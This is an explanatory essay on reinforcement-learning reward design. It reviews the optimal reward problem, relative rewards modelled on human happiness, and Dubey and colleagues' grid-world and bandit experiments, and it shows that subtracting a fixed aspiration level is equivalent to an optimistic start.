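# Rewards based on expectations and comparisons: do they help agents achieve what their designers intend?

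## What a reward is for: stating the goal and guiding the learner

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward usually counts something the designer cares about, such as points in a game. A designer can also score the agent relative to the result it expected, a fixed target, its own earlier results, or the results of others. A reward usually both defines the goal and guides the agent's learning. Whether relative scoring helps the agent do what its designer intends depends on which of these two purposes the reward is serving.

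### How an agent learns from reward

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a small simulated world, a grid of 36 squares with some walls. One corner holds an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. At each step the agent can move one square, pick up a worm or eat. If the agent carries an uneaten worm to the fish corner, it can catch and eat a fish there. It earns a reward of 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish and nothing for anything else.

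The state is what the agent observes at each step: its square, whether it is carrying a worm, and how hungry it is. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. One policy is to stand beside the worms and eat, which earns 0.04 per step, or 1.0 every 25 steps. The round trip to fish takes fewer than 25 steps here, so fishing is the better policy, but the agent doesn't know any of this at the start.

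Sorg's agent learns by a standard method, Q-learning. It keeps a table of action values. Each entry, Q(s,a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount factor γ, here 0.99, so a fish ten steps away counts as about 0.90. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

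Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the table's previous estimate. The learning rate α, here 0.1, is the fraction of that gap the agent closes in each update.

Suppose every entry starts at zero and the agent eats its first fish. The value of eating in that state rises from 0 to 0.1. The move that brought the agent to the fish still has a value of zero, and on the next trip it rises only to about 0.01 (0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1). The effect of the fish on the agent's values spreads back towards the worms by about one step per trip, while eating a worm gives a reward immediately.

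An agent that always took the action with the highest value would settle on worms as soon as it had tasted one. So the agent acts at random with probability ε, here 0.1. Random actions let it discover fishing, but they also lead it to eat the bait by accident on the way. Sorg found that the more randomly the agent acted, the longer it had to live for fishing to be worth learning.

### Saying what counts, and steering towards it

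*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) distinguishes between two functions of a reward, defining success and guiding the agent from incompetence to mastery. The *objective reward* is the score, set by the task, whose total the designer wants the agent to maximise. The *training reward*, which the paper calls the subjective reward, is the score the agent learns from. The two are usually identical in practice, but they don't have to be. A designer who wants a chess program to win might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen, because wins are too rare for the program to learn much from them about any single move.

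The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected running total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proved exactly when this is true. The designer's preferences over possible courses of events must satisfy the four usual axioms of rational choice: they cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, ignore whatever two gambles have in common, and treat any option ranked between two others as equal to some gamble between those two. Under a fifth axiom, putting the same event before two alternatives may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event. A reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a suitable discount, can reproduce the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

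The steering job has different requirements, and a reward that states the goal perfectly can be a poor teacher.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of training reward into an optimisation problem, with evolution in the role of designer. In Sorg's later version the designer is an engineer. The designer fixes an agent G, an environment M and a set of candidate training rewards, and looks for

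R* = the R that maximises E[ U(h) ], where h is the history that G produces in M when it learns from R.

U(h) is the total objective reward over the history h. The designer gives the agent a candidate reward, runs it for its whole lifetime, and scores that lifetime by the objective reward alone, including early mistakes. The designer then chooses the candidate with the highest average score. If the objective reward is itself a candidate, the chosen reward must do at least as well on average. This follows from the definition, but only experiments can show the size of any gain.

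In the fishing world, the best training rewards produced a substantial gain. Sorg searched for them separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's own ranking. The agent could have learned to fish in that time but would have had too few steps left to benefit. From 26,000 steps upward, the best reward strongly favoured fish and penalised worms, which kept the agent from being distracted on its way across the grid. Agents with these rewards took up fishing at lifetimes of 26,000 steps, whereas agents with the objective reward needed about 40,000.

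Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the designer's ranking, but it does change how attractive untried actions look at the start. Sorg made the comparison fair by giving the objective reward the best constant for each lifetime, and the specially designed rewards still performed better.

Besides a short life, an agent can be limited by a wrong model of the world. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a foraging experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues in which a worm sat at the end of one of three corridors, visible to the agent only from the same square. The agent planned using a learned model that wrongly treated what the agent could currently see as the complete state of the world. When rewarded only for eating, it kept returning to places where food had once been and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 60.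 When the training reward was mostly for doing things it had not done recently, with a little for eating, the agent kept moving and ate about 409, even though its model was just as wrong.

The benefit can depend on the size of the reward or penalty. In the 2009 experiments, an agent needed water to eat, although only eating counted towards its score. Every training reward that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward made drinking too attractive, agents were seldom thirsty but ate little.

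The search takes a lot of simulated experience. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 rewards for the thirsty agent, with lives of 75,000 steps each. A designer who can simulate that much experience may have simpler ways to use it, such as training one agent for longer. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, later gave a method that adjusts the training reward during a single life, in whatever direction increases the objective reward.

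By definition, an agent with no limits already collects the most objective reward that any behaviour could collect in its environment, so giving it a different reward cannot raise the total. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied an agent that could see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. With eight steps, enough to reach food from any square, the objective reward was already as good as any other. A different reward helped only between these extremes, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would.

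The "no limits" condition is hard to meet. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a world that does not change, but an agent that lives for only 20,000 steps may run out of time first. Discounting usually creates a further mismatch, because designers often care about the undiscounted total over the agent's life, while the agent maximises a discounted one.

### Happiness as a training reward

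The idea of a *relative* reward comes from the study of people. People get used to good fortune, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill, and they compare what they have with what others have or what they hoped for. Both habits make people less content, so why would evolution have kept them?

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, present an economic model in which evolution is, metaphorically, the designer. Its objective is output, such as the amount of fruit a creature gathers. The creature chooses the option with the highest expected happiness, and evolution sets the function that converts fruit into happiness. Happiness has a floor and a ceiling, and the creature cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

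Rayo and Becker (2005) explain in an earlier draft that the result depends on limits to both the creature's discrimination and its range of happiness. If discrimination were perfect, any happiness function that rises with output would rank the options correctly. If happiness had no ceiling, it could rise so steeply with output that even tiny differences were obvious. Under both limits, the optimal function concentrates the available range of happiness where the choice is close. This function is a step, with minimum happiness below a reference point and maximum happiness above it. As the creature's discrimination improves, the reference point approaches the output expected from the best available choice.

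As an invented example, suppose the best option yields 10 fruits on average and a slightly worse one yields 9, both varying by luck with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the two options differ in expected happiness by 0.01. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 fruits, they differ by about 0.20.

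The reward threshold has to move when circumstances change. Otherwise, after lasting good luck, every option would clear the old threshold and all would feel alike. In the simplest case, where luck carries over from one period to the next, the best reference point is the creature's own last result, which produces habituation. Where a whole group shares the same luck, the best reference point is the group's average result, which produces social comparison. Both reference points subtract luck, so that what remains reflects the creature's choice.

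This is the optimal reward problem with a different limit. The creature has trouble telling options apart, whereas the fishing agent ran out of time. Rayo and Becker also assume that the creature cares only about its happiness in the current period. A creature that looked further ahead, and knew that today's harvest would become tomorrow's standard, might do better by gathering less today. They avoid this problem with a reference point that depends on what the creature could have achieved, so gathering less does not lower it.

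### Two places for a comparison

That loophole depends on where the comparison is made. If the comparison is part of the training reward, the agent accumulates "result minus reference" over its life. The difference then affects the value of every earlier action, so the agent can gain by doing things that lower the reference in future. Dubey and colleagues put their comparisons in the training reward when they tested expectations and targets in simulated learners.

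The comparison can also be part of the update, the rule by which the agent changes its behaviour. The prediction error in Q-learning is one such comparison. Once the estimates are right, the error averages zero, but the action values keep their full size, so the agent still prefers fish to worms. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, make a similar comparison. After each attempt, they change the probability of the chosen action in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its score minus a *baseline*, a reference score that the agent gains no reward by changing.

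If two actions score 100 and 102, an update without a baseline raises the probability of whichever one the agent tries, by nearly the same amount. With a baseline of 101, it lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second. A well-chosen baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing the goal, because its contribution averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The average contribution is b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a), where b is the baseline and π(a) is the probability of action a. The sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. This argument requires that b not depend on the action.

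### Three questions to ask of any comparison

A method has *policy invariance* if its comparison leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer can then use it without worrying that a more capable or longer-lived agent will pursue something else. The penalty on fish lacks this property. It was the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps, but an agent trained with it sticks to worms, and by step 26,000 an agent with the fishing reward has overtaken the first agent.

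Whether a change of reward helps the agent learn good behaviour faster is a separate question from whether it preserves the best policy. A change can preserve the best policy but make it slower to find. It can also alter the best policy and still help a short-lived agent collect more of the original reward. These effects depend on the agent and its environment, so answering the question mostly requires experiments.

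The optimal reward problem takes the objective reward as given, and Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences. If they don't, in his example, a self-driving car might use the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise it. When the objective reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, a better training reward makes the agent reach the wrong result sooner.

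## The simulations that tested expectations and comparisons

Dubey and colleagues tested relative rewards in small simulated worlds where the designer clearly wants the agent to collect as much food or payment as it can. They wanted to know whether an agent collects more over its life when its training reward includes expectations or a target. As in the optimal reward problem, they scored every agent by objective reward alone.

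### The reward and the search

The training reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s,a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The first term is the objective reward r. The second, the *expectation term*, is r minus the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took. The third, the *comparison term*, is r minus the *aspiration level* ρ, a target reward per step that the designer supplies. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on f instead of r.

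The expectation term resembles the prediction error but leaves out the value of the next state. It subtracts an estimate of all future reward from the reward for a single step, so it is usually negative once the agent has learned to value an action highly. Dubey and colleagues chose this form to represent short-sighted expectations.

Setting some weights to zero gives seven categories of reward: each term alone, each pair, and all three together. The researchers tried all 1,330 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1, along with about twenty aspiration levels between 0.001 and 1. They also tuned the learning rate α and the random-action rate ε. All action values started at zero, and the discount factor was 0.99. The researchers ran each agent once in each of 100 worlds, which differed in the positions of the agent, the food and the hazards. For each category, they reported the average score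 of the best agent.

### Four grid worlds

The basic world is a grid of 7 × 7 squares with some internal walls. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, but one action in ten is replaced by one of the others. Food lies in one of four squares at the top right and gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there. The agent starts at the bottom left, about 12 steps from the food by the best route. Two poison squares give a reward of −1 each time, and two sinkholes give a reward of 0 and hold the agent with 95% probability at every step. The pattern of results was the same without these hazards.

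In the simplest version, the agent can stay on the food once it finds it, so it needs to learn only one route in its 2,500 steps. In the second version, the food square sends the agent to a random square on arrival, so the agent has to learn a route from every square over 12,500 steps. In the third version, the agent can stay, but the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps of the agent's 5,000 steps. The fourth version uses a 13 × 13 grid, where the food is about twice as far away and again sends the agent to a random square. The table gives the average total objective reward, with the standard deviation across worlds in brackets.

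| Training reward | Fixed food, agent can stay | Fixed food, agent sent away | Moving food | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1,322 (645) | 383 (185) | 840 (578) | very low |
| Expectation only | 1,447 (589) | 385 (215) | 1,483 (767) | very low |
| Comparison only | 2,097 (219) | 772 (180) | 2,669 (540) | 103 (40) |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 (243) | 757 (179) | 2,846 (588) | 130 (43) |

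Because some actions go astray, even a perfect agent in the first world would spend only a little over 90% of its time on the food. At that rate, a score of 2,097 corresponds to settling on the food after roughly 200 steps, and 1,322 to settling after more than 1,000. The objective-only agents' scores varied widely, which suggests that some found the food early and others very late.

When the food stayed in one place, the comparison term provided all the benefit. Combining it with the objective reward gave 2,095 and 764 in the two versions, and adding the expectation term as well gave 2,067 and 752. The expectation term mattered more when the food moved or was far away.

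The best aspiration level depended on the world. It was 0.9 where the agent could stay on the food, but only 0.05 where the agent was sent away and even the best agent ate once every 16 steps. Scores fell when the level was higher or lower. With a level of −0.1, for example, every empty square would give a reward of 0.1, so the agent would have little reason to look for food.

### The four-state example, step by step

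To explain these results, Dubey and colleagues used a corridor of four squares, s₁ to s₄. The agent starts in s₁ and the food is in s₄. It can move left, move right or stay, and each action always has its intended effect. The learning rate is 0.1 and the aspiration level is 0.95.

The comparison agent receives a reward of 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 on an empty square. Suppose it begins by staying in s₁. The value of staying there falls from 0 to −0.095, while the two untried actions still have a value of 0, so it tries one of them next. When it moves right, the value of that action also falls to −0.095, but the agent is now in s₂, where it has tried nothing and every action has a value of 0. In s₂ and s₃, too, it prefers any untried action to those it has already tried there. When it steps into s₄, it receives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, its first positive reward, and it soon learns to stay there.

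An agent trained on the objective reward gets 0 everywhere until it reaches the food. Until then, all its values remain at 0, so in s₂ it is as likely to turn back as to go on. If it picks at random among three equal actions, it needs 18 steps on average to reach s₄, when 3 would be enough. The expectation-only agent has the same problem, because a reward of 0 minus an estimate of 0 is 0.

Dubey and colleagues therefore describe comparison as an incentive to explore. In the 7 × 7 grid, the comparison agent spent far less time on empty squares than the other two agents, which fits this account. The effect is similar to that of an optimistic start, in which untried actions begin with high values.

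Suppose that, in the same corridor, the food moves from s₄ to s₁ after the agent has stayed on it long enough for its estimates to settle. Before the move, staying in s₄ is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 with the objective reward alone, 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 with the comparison term, and 1.04 with both relative terms.

The objective-only agent now gets 0 for staying. But its estimate of the next step is still 0.99 × 100, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the value of staying falls by only 0.1% per step. It would take almost 700 steps to halve, which is more than half the time before the food moves again in the 7 × 7 grid. The comparison agent receives −0.95 per step, so its value of staying falls from 5 to 0 in about 50 steps. An agent with both the comparison and expectation terms also has its own estimate subtracted from its reward, and its value falls from 1.04 to 0 in only about 7 steps. Both terms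 therefore help an agent leave a place that no longer gives a reward, although the expectation term also makes the agent effectively look less far ahead.

There can be too much of this. Among the expectation-only agents in the moving-food world, those with an intermediate weight on expectations did best.

### Aversion to food in the large grid

In the 13 × 13 grid, the comparison term alone was no longer enough. Adding expectations raised the average from 103 to 130, and using all three terms gave 134. To find out why, Dubey and colleagues removed the hazards and always returned the agent to the starting area after it ate. The average was then 132 (standard deviation 16) for the comparison agent, 145 (11) for the agent that also had expectations, and 153 (14) for the agent with all three terms.

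In one run, the comparison agent learned to take three steps to reach the food from the square just left of it, when one would have been enough. It also visited some nearby empty squares more often than the food. The proposed explanation is that the agent develops an aversion to the food because eating sends it back to the start. Every visit there brings a deduction, so the starting squares acquire negative values. The expectation term limits this aversion, because subtracting a negative estimate adds to the reward.

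The corridor shows how such an aversion could arise. The agent returns to s₁ whenever it eats, and the researchers deliberately set the aspiration level at 0.6, when the best value was 0.2. A trip of three moves earns 1 and loses 1.8 in deductions, for a net loss of 0.8. The more often the agent takes the correct route, the lower it values that route. By step 60 it prefers to go left in s₁ and to stay in s₂, actions it has tried less often. By step 100 its values for those actions have also fallen, and it is back on the correct route. The agent with both relative terms kept to the correct route throughout.

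This explanation works for the corridor but is hard to accept for the large grid, where the aspiration level was only 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99, deductions of 0.001 can't add up to more than 0.1, while food gives a reward of 1. Once the agent has learned the value of stepping onto the food, that value can't fall below about 0.9, however low the values of the starting squares are. More likely, the agent found a roundabout route first. The comparison term encourages exploration only until the agent finds something better than zero, so once the first step of a detour has a positive value, the agent no longer prefers an untried direct step, whose value is still zero.

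Dubey and colleagues also tried lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life, and report that this beat the agent with both relative terms. But the paper gives the same average (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for both agents, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. A cut from 0.001 to 0.0009 also seems far too small to explain an improvement from 132 to 145. The case for changing targets depends on the second set of experiments.

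### Four bandit tasks

A multi-armed bandit is a choice between several slot machines, or arms, each of which pays a random amount around its own average. The agent only has to find the best arm and keep pulling it, with no squares to move between. Each task had ten arms, and each agent made 5,000 pulls in each of 2,000 runs. Dubey and colleagues compared an agent trained on the objective reward with one with a fixed aspiration level and one whose aspiration level the designer could change during the agent's life. They left out the expectation term because it made little difference here.

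| Task | Objective only | Fixed target | Changing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-separated arms | 4,384 (220) | 4,649 (183) | 4,796 (326) |
| Near-identical arms | 4,792 (135) | 4,786 (133) | 4,791 (133) |
| Arms reshuffled halfway | 4,191 (180) | 4,561 (235) | 4,559 (240) |
| Constantly drifting arms | 32,220 (9,930) | 30,880 (9,933) | 34,609 (10,718) |

In the first task, the best arm gave an average reward of 1 and the others averaged between −1 and 0.9, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best fixed target was 3.5. With a target of 1, the best arm's average, the agent would settle for a poor arm that happened to give a high reward once. Almost no single reward reaches 3.5, so every arm falls short of that target and the agent tries the others without needing random actions.

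That last point explains much of the gain. The objective-only agent chose at random on a tenth of its pulls throughout its life. A random pull yields about 0.95 less reward than the best arm, so 500 of them lowered its total by about 470. Even if this agent had known the best arm from the start, it would have averaged about 4,530, less than the fixed-target agent scored. Reducing the rate of random actions over time could have recovered much of that loss without any target.

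The best changing target rose from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 pulls. It did better still, but a standard exploration rule beat every comparison agent on this task, with an average of 4,876 (171). The rule, *Upper Confidence Bound* or UCB, always pulls the arm k with the highest value of

Q(k) + √(2 ln t / N(k))

where Q(k) is the arm's average payment so far, t is the number of pulls made in total and N(k) is the number of times the agent has pulled arm k. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns more about an arm. UCB thus directs its exploration to the arms it knows least about, and it learns from the objective reward itself.

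When the other arms gave average rewards between 0.87 and 0.97, comparison did not help. An agent choosing arms at random would have earned an average total reward of about 4,640, so there was little to gain, and the differences between arms were small compared with the variation in individual rewards. UCB still picked the best arm more often than the other agents did. Dubey and colleagues liken the comparison agents' position to the "paradox of choice", the psychological term for the dissatisfaction that many similar options can bring.

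In the third task, the arms swapped their payments at random after 2,500 pulls. The fixed target gave agents a clear advantage, and changing the target during an agent's life brought no further benefit. After the swap, the comparison agents also overtook UCB, whose standard form assumes that payments stay the same.

In the fourth task, each arm's average reward drifted a little at every step. The best agent had a target that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 per step. Dubey and colleagues explain that a rising target keeps the agent exploring. This follows from the update rule, which scores the arm being pulled against the current target but leaves a neglected arm with the score it earned against an older, lower one. After 1,000 steps without a pull, an arm has gained 5 points relative to the arm in use. The agent eventually tries it again, which is useful when its rewards may have improved.

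The fixed-target agent came last in this task, but its shortfall of 1,340 is more likely to come from the choice of learning rate than from the target. The researchers conclude that fixed aspirations are harmful under constant change. However, a fixed target lowers the value of every arm by the same amount, so after several pulls of each arm it has almost no effect on which one looks best. The fixed-target agent also had a learning rate of 0.1, while the objective-only agent had 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.8 and a target of 0.5, the smallest in the search, a fixed-target agent should have scored about as well as the objective-only agent.

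### Could the gains be luck?

In the grid experiments, Dubey and colleagues picked the best agent in each category and reported its score on the same 100 worlds they had used to pick it, which makes the winner look better than it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of 1,000 equally good settings, where the highest measured average will almost certainly overestimate the true one, and testing more settings pushes it higher. A method with more settings to tune can therefore appear to win without being better. The usual remedy is to score the chosen agent again on fresh runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends separate random seeds for this final test, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) goes further and recommends separate environments.

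The comparison agents also had an aspiration level to tune, so the search as described covered about 16,000 settings for them and 800 for the objective-only agents. Trying more settings makes a lucky high score more likely, and the size of this bias depends on how precisely the researchers measured each average. The standard error of an average over 100 worlds is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 22 points for the comparison agent in the first grid world. If 16,000 equally good settings each had an error of that size, the luckiest would exceed the true average by less than 100 points. Even with the much larger spread of the objective-only agents, the excess would be below 300. The observed gap was 775, so this bias can't have produced it.

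The published results contain another measure of the noise. Multiplying every training reward by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's choices, because its values start at zero and scale by the same number. Every expectation-only agent therefore makes the same choices as one of the agents that combine expectation with the objective reward, where the added reward only changes the scale. The best scores in those two categories should be equal, but in the first grid world they were 1,447 and 1,322. That difference of 125 must come from chance or from gaps in the search, and it is a sixth of the difference between comparison and the objective reward.

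The same test supports the comparison term where the agent is sent away after eating and where the food moves, with gaps of 388 and 1,829. The evidence that adding expectations to comparison helps when the food moves is much weaker. The difference was 177, with a standard error of about 80, and the combined category had an extra weight to tune, so selection could account for all of it. The evidence for adding expectations is stronger in the large grid, where the gap of 27 was more than four times its standard error and the agent with both relative terms again did best in the simplified version. In the bandit tasks, the averages over 2,000 runs are very precise, and the differences among well-separated arms are far too large to be chance.

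*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) tested the same seven categories in 300 worlds, on similar 7 × 7 grids without poison or sinkholes. With fixed food, comparison scored 2,272 (69) and the objective reward scored 1,859 (339). This paper too reported the best agents' scores without a separate test, but a second group found the same winner with new code and new worlds, which is good evidence that the effect is real. The two categories that should tie both scored 1,973.

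The gap in this repeat was 414, little more than half the original. The random-action rate may partly explain the difference. In the 2022 study, every agent in the simplest grid acted at random 1% of the time, which is below the reported search range of 10% to 90%. When Petrowski and Gašić allowed a rate of either 1% or 10% in each category, the best objective-only agent used 10%. The absence of hazards could also have helped that agent.

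They were mainly interested in a fourth term, a "pain" signal that the agent infers from its own rewards, and one version of it unintentionally tests the aspiration level. In their "chronic pain" model, outcomes carry no information about pain, so the agent's estimate of being in pain stays at about 0.78 throughout. The pain term subtracts a multiple of this estimate, which is the same as subtracting a fixed target. With fixed food, adding this term to the objective reward raised the score from 1,859 to 2,266, almost exactly what the comparison term achieved. With moving food, it raised the score from 1,587 to 4,142.

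### A weak rival and a known future

The grid results show that comparison is better than almost undirected wandering, but not that it is better than other ways of exploring. An agent that starts with all values at zero, in a world that gives zero reward almost everywhere, has nothing to guide it until it stumbles on food. Dubey and colleagues chose this simple learner to see what relative rewards could do for it, and they acknowledge that sparse rewards often call for more sophisticated exploration. In the two unchanging bandit tasks, they also tested UCB, a rule designed for exploration. It collected the most reward when the arms were well separated and picked the best arm most often when they were nearly identical.

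Tuning over a whole life is a further problem in the worlds that change. The designer chose the rewards and learning rates after seeing how agents fared through every move of the food, and chose the steadily rising target to suit a drift of known speed over exactly 5,000 steps. *Position* (2024), a paper on agents that must keep learning indefinitely, points out that such tuning is possible only in a simulator. It proposes tuning an agent on a small initial part of its life and then keeping the settings fixed for the rest. A designer who tuned only on the steps before the food first moved would have had no sign that forgetting quickly would be useful.

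### Reading the training reward as happiness

To draw parallels with psychology, Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's training reward at each moment as its happiness, an assumption they acknowledge is simplistic. Under this assumption, the agents that collect the most objective reward tend to be moderately unhappy. Agents with very low targets are content but achieve little, while those with very high targets are miserable and also do badly. The expectation-only agent is briefly happier after its first visits to the food and then returns to a steady level, much like the hedonic treadmill. When the arms are nearly identical, comparison makes the agent unhappy without improving its performance.

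The constantly drifting bandit is the most extreme case. By the last pull, the rising target reaches 26.5, while even the best arm pays only about 11 on average. By this measure, the agent that earns the most also becomes increasingly dissatisfied.

*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) found that people's moment-to-moment happiness during a gambling task depended on recent expectations and prediction errors, not on how much they had earned. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge) used a task in which the size of a reward and its probability were unrelated, to separate their influences, and found that happiness followed learning. Neither study gives a reason to equate happiness with a training reward that includes a fixed target.

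Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue against equating happiness with reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but if happiness were reward, it could make the agent arbitrarily happy or unhappy. They propose that happiness is instead the prediction error, so an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero. Their check against human data was inconclusive because prediction error matched reported happiness about as well as total reward did, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.59.

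Whether the comparison agents are unhappy depends on how happiness is defined. In the task with near-identical arms, an agent with a target of 3.5 gets a training reward of about −2.5 per pull, compared with nearly 1 for the objective-only agent, so it is unhappy if happiness is the training reward. If happiness is the prediction error, both agents average zero happiness once they have learned what rewards the arms give, because the agent with the target has come to expect −2.5.

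## Subtracting a fixed target from the reward

Most of the gains in the grid worlds came from the comparison term, r − ρ, which subtracts the same target from every reward. The subtraction matters, even though it leaves the rewards in the same order, because the agent's table starts out full of zeros, and zero is a high value when every empty square gives −0.9.

### An optimistic start in disguise

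The Q-learning rule gives the exact size of this effect. Let Q′ be the table of an agent that learns from r − ρ. After each step it makes the update

Q′(s,a) ← Q′(s,a) + α [ r − ρ + γ max Q′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a) ]

Now add the same constant, c = ρ/(1 − γ), to every entry and call the new table Q. Since Q′ = Q − c, the term in brackets becomes

r − ρ + γ max Q(s′,a′) − γc − Q(s,a) + c

The constants add up to (1 − γ)c − ρ, which is zero. This leaves r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), the ordinary prediction error of an agent that learns from r. So subtracting ρ from every reward and starting every action value at zero is equivalent to leaving the rewards alone and starting every action value at ρ/(1 − γ). The two agents' value tables always differ by exactly c, so the same action has the highest value in both. Given the same random numbers, the two agents make the same choice at every step.

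The constant c is the value of receiving ρ at every step forever, because ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ). An agent with a target therefore begins as if every untried action led to the target reward at every step from then on. With the best target in the first grid world, 0.9, and a discount factor of 0.99, every action starts with a value of 90. Staying on the food would be worth 100 if every action worked as intended, and is worth a little over 90 when one action in ten does not.

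In the four-square corridor, a target of 0.95 corresponds to a starting value of 95. An agent that stays in s₁ gets 0 now and expects 0.99 × 95 = 94.05 from the future, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the value of staying falls from 95 to 94.905, the same 0.095 drop as in the comparison agent's own table. The true value of moving right from s₁ is about 98, so a starting value of 95 is too low for the best action. It still makes the agent explore, because it only has to exceed the values of the actions the agent has tried, and those are below 95 until the agent finds food.

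Because the tables differ by a constant, subtracting a fixed target from the reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. It affects only how the agent learns. It is also the simplest case of potential-based shaping, a wider family of reward changes that preserve the best policy.

In their supplement, Dubey and colleagues compared an optimistic start with the comparison term and concluded that the term does not reduce to such a start. But the algebra shows that it does for a fixed target in their grid worlds, because each agent has one uninterrupted life and learns by Q-learning from a table of zeros, which is all the derivation requires. The equivalence holds only if the starting value is exactly ρ/(1 − γ), and it is easy to choose one that is too low. A start of 1, the size of the largest reward, seems optimistic but corresponds to a target of only 0.01. A target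 of 0.9 corresponds to a start of 90, so an experiment that uses any other start compares two different targets, and one may well do better than the other. Their conclusion does hold for targets that change during an agent's life, because no single starting value can reproduce those.

The equivalence also explains why comparison helped when the food moved. In Dubey and colleagues' corridor run, the food leaves s₄ after 50 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of staying there has by then risen only from 95 to about 95.2, while untried actions are still valued at 95. After about three steps without food, the value of staying drops below 95 and the agent tries something else. An agent that has spent longer on the food takes longer to leave, because the value of staying keeps rising towards 100. For an agent whose values started at zero, untried actions are still valued at zero, so the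 value of staying has much further to fall. However, each search reduces the initial optimism, so a fixed target helps less as the agent tries more of its actions.

### What the size of the target does

Until it first finds food or poison, the size of the target doesn't affect the agent's choices. Every training reward before then is −ρ, so doubling ρ doubles every entry in the table and leaves the entries in the same order. The agent turns to untried actions as reliably with a target of 0.001 as with a target of 0.9.

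Once the agent has found a route that earns reward, the size of the target ρ determines whether it keeps searching. If the route earns more than ρ per step, its value rises above the starting value and the agent keeps to it. If the route earns less, its value falls below the starting value and the agent goes back to actions it has tried less often.

The targets that did best in the simulations fit this. They were 0.9 where a perfect agent would earn a little over 0.9 per step, 0.05 where the best agent earned 0.0625, and 0.2 in the corridor with a return to s₁ after each meal, where the best policy earns a third of a unit per step. A target slightly below what the best policy earns lets the agent settle on that policy but not on much worse ones.

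In the first grid world, the agent could settle in only one good place, so a much lower target should have worked too. The best agent that combined the objective reward with comparison effectively had such a target. It gave each a weight of 0.4 and used a target of 0.9, so its training reward was 0.4r + 0.4(r − 0.9), which equals 0.8(r − 0.45). Apart from scale, the agent was equivalent to a comparison agent with a target of 0.45 and a start of 45. It scored 2,095, compared with 2,097 for the agent with a start of 90.

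The large grid is an exception, with a best target of 0.001, far below what a good policy could earn there. A likely reason is that the agent has too little time to explore. It has 845 actions to try (five in each of 169 squares), compared with 245 in the small grid, but the same 12,500 steps. A target close to the best possible result would make it spend much of its lifetime trying them. When the target is 0.001, every action starts with a value of 0.1, so the agent settles for almost any route that leads to food.

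### When the target is too high

If no policy can reach the target, every action turns out worse than the agent expects. Dubey and colleagues deliberately gave their corridor agent such a target, 0.6, which corresponds to starting its value estimates at 60. No action in the corridor has a true value above about 34.

The values therefore have a long way to fall, and the first update to an action on an empty square lowers its value by only 0.06. While the values fall, the agent keeps switching to whichever action it has tried least, since that action has lost the least value. The researchers described the resulting lapses as aversion to the food, but the agent was still exploring and had not yet tried the wrong actions often enough to rule them out.

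The harm is temporary because the best policy hasn't changed, and an agent with enough time and exploration would still find it. But a short-lived agent may spend most of its life checking actions it could have ignored with a lower target.

### Targets in bandit tasks

A bandit task has no next state, so the update includes no future rewards. Subtracting ρ from every reward is therefore equivalent to starting each arm's value estimate at ρ rather than ρ/(1 − γ).

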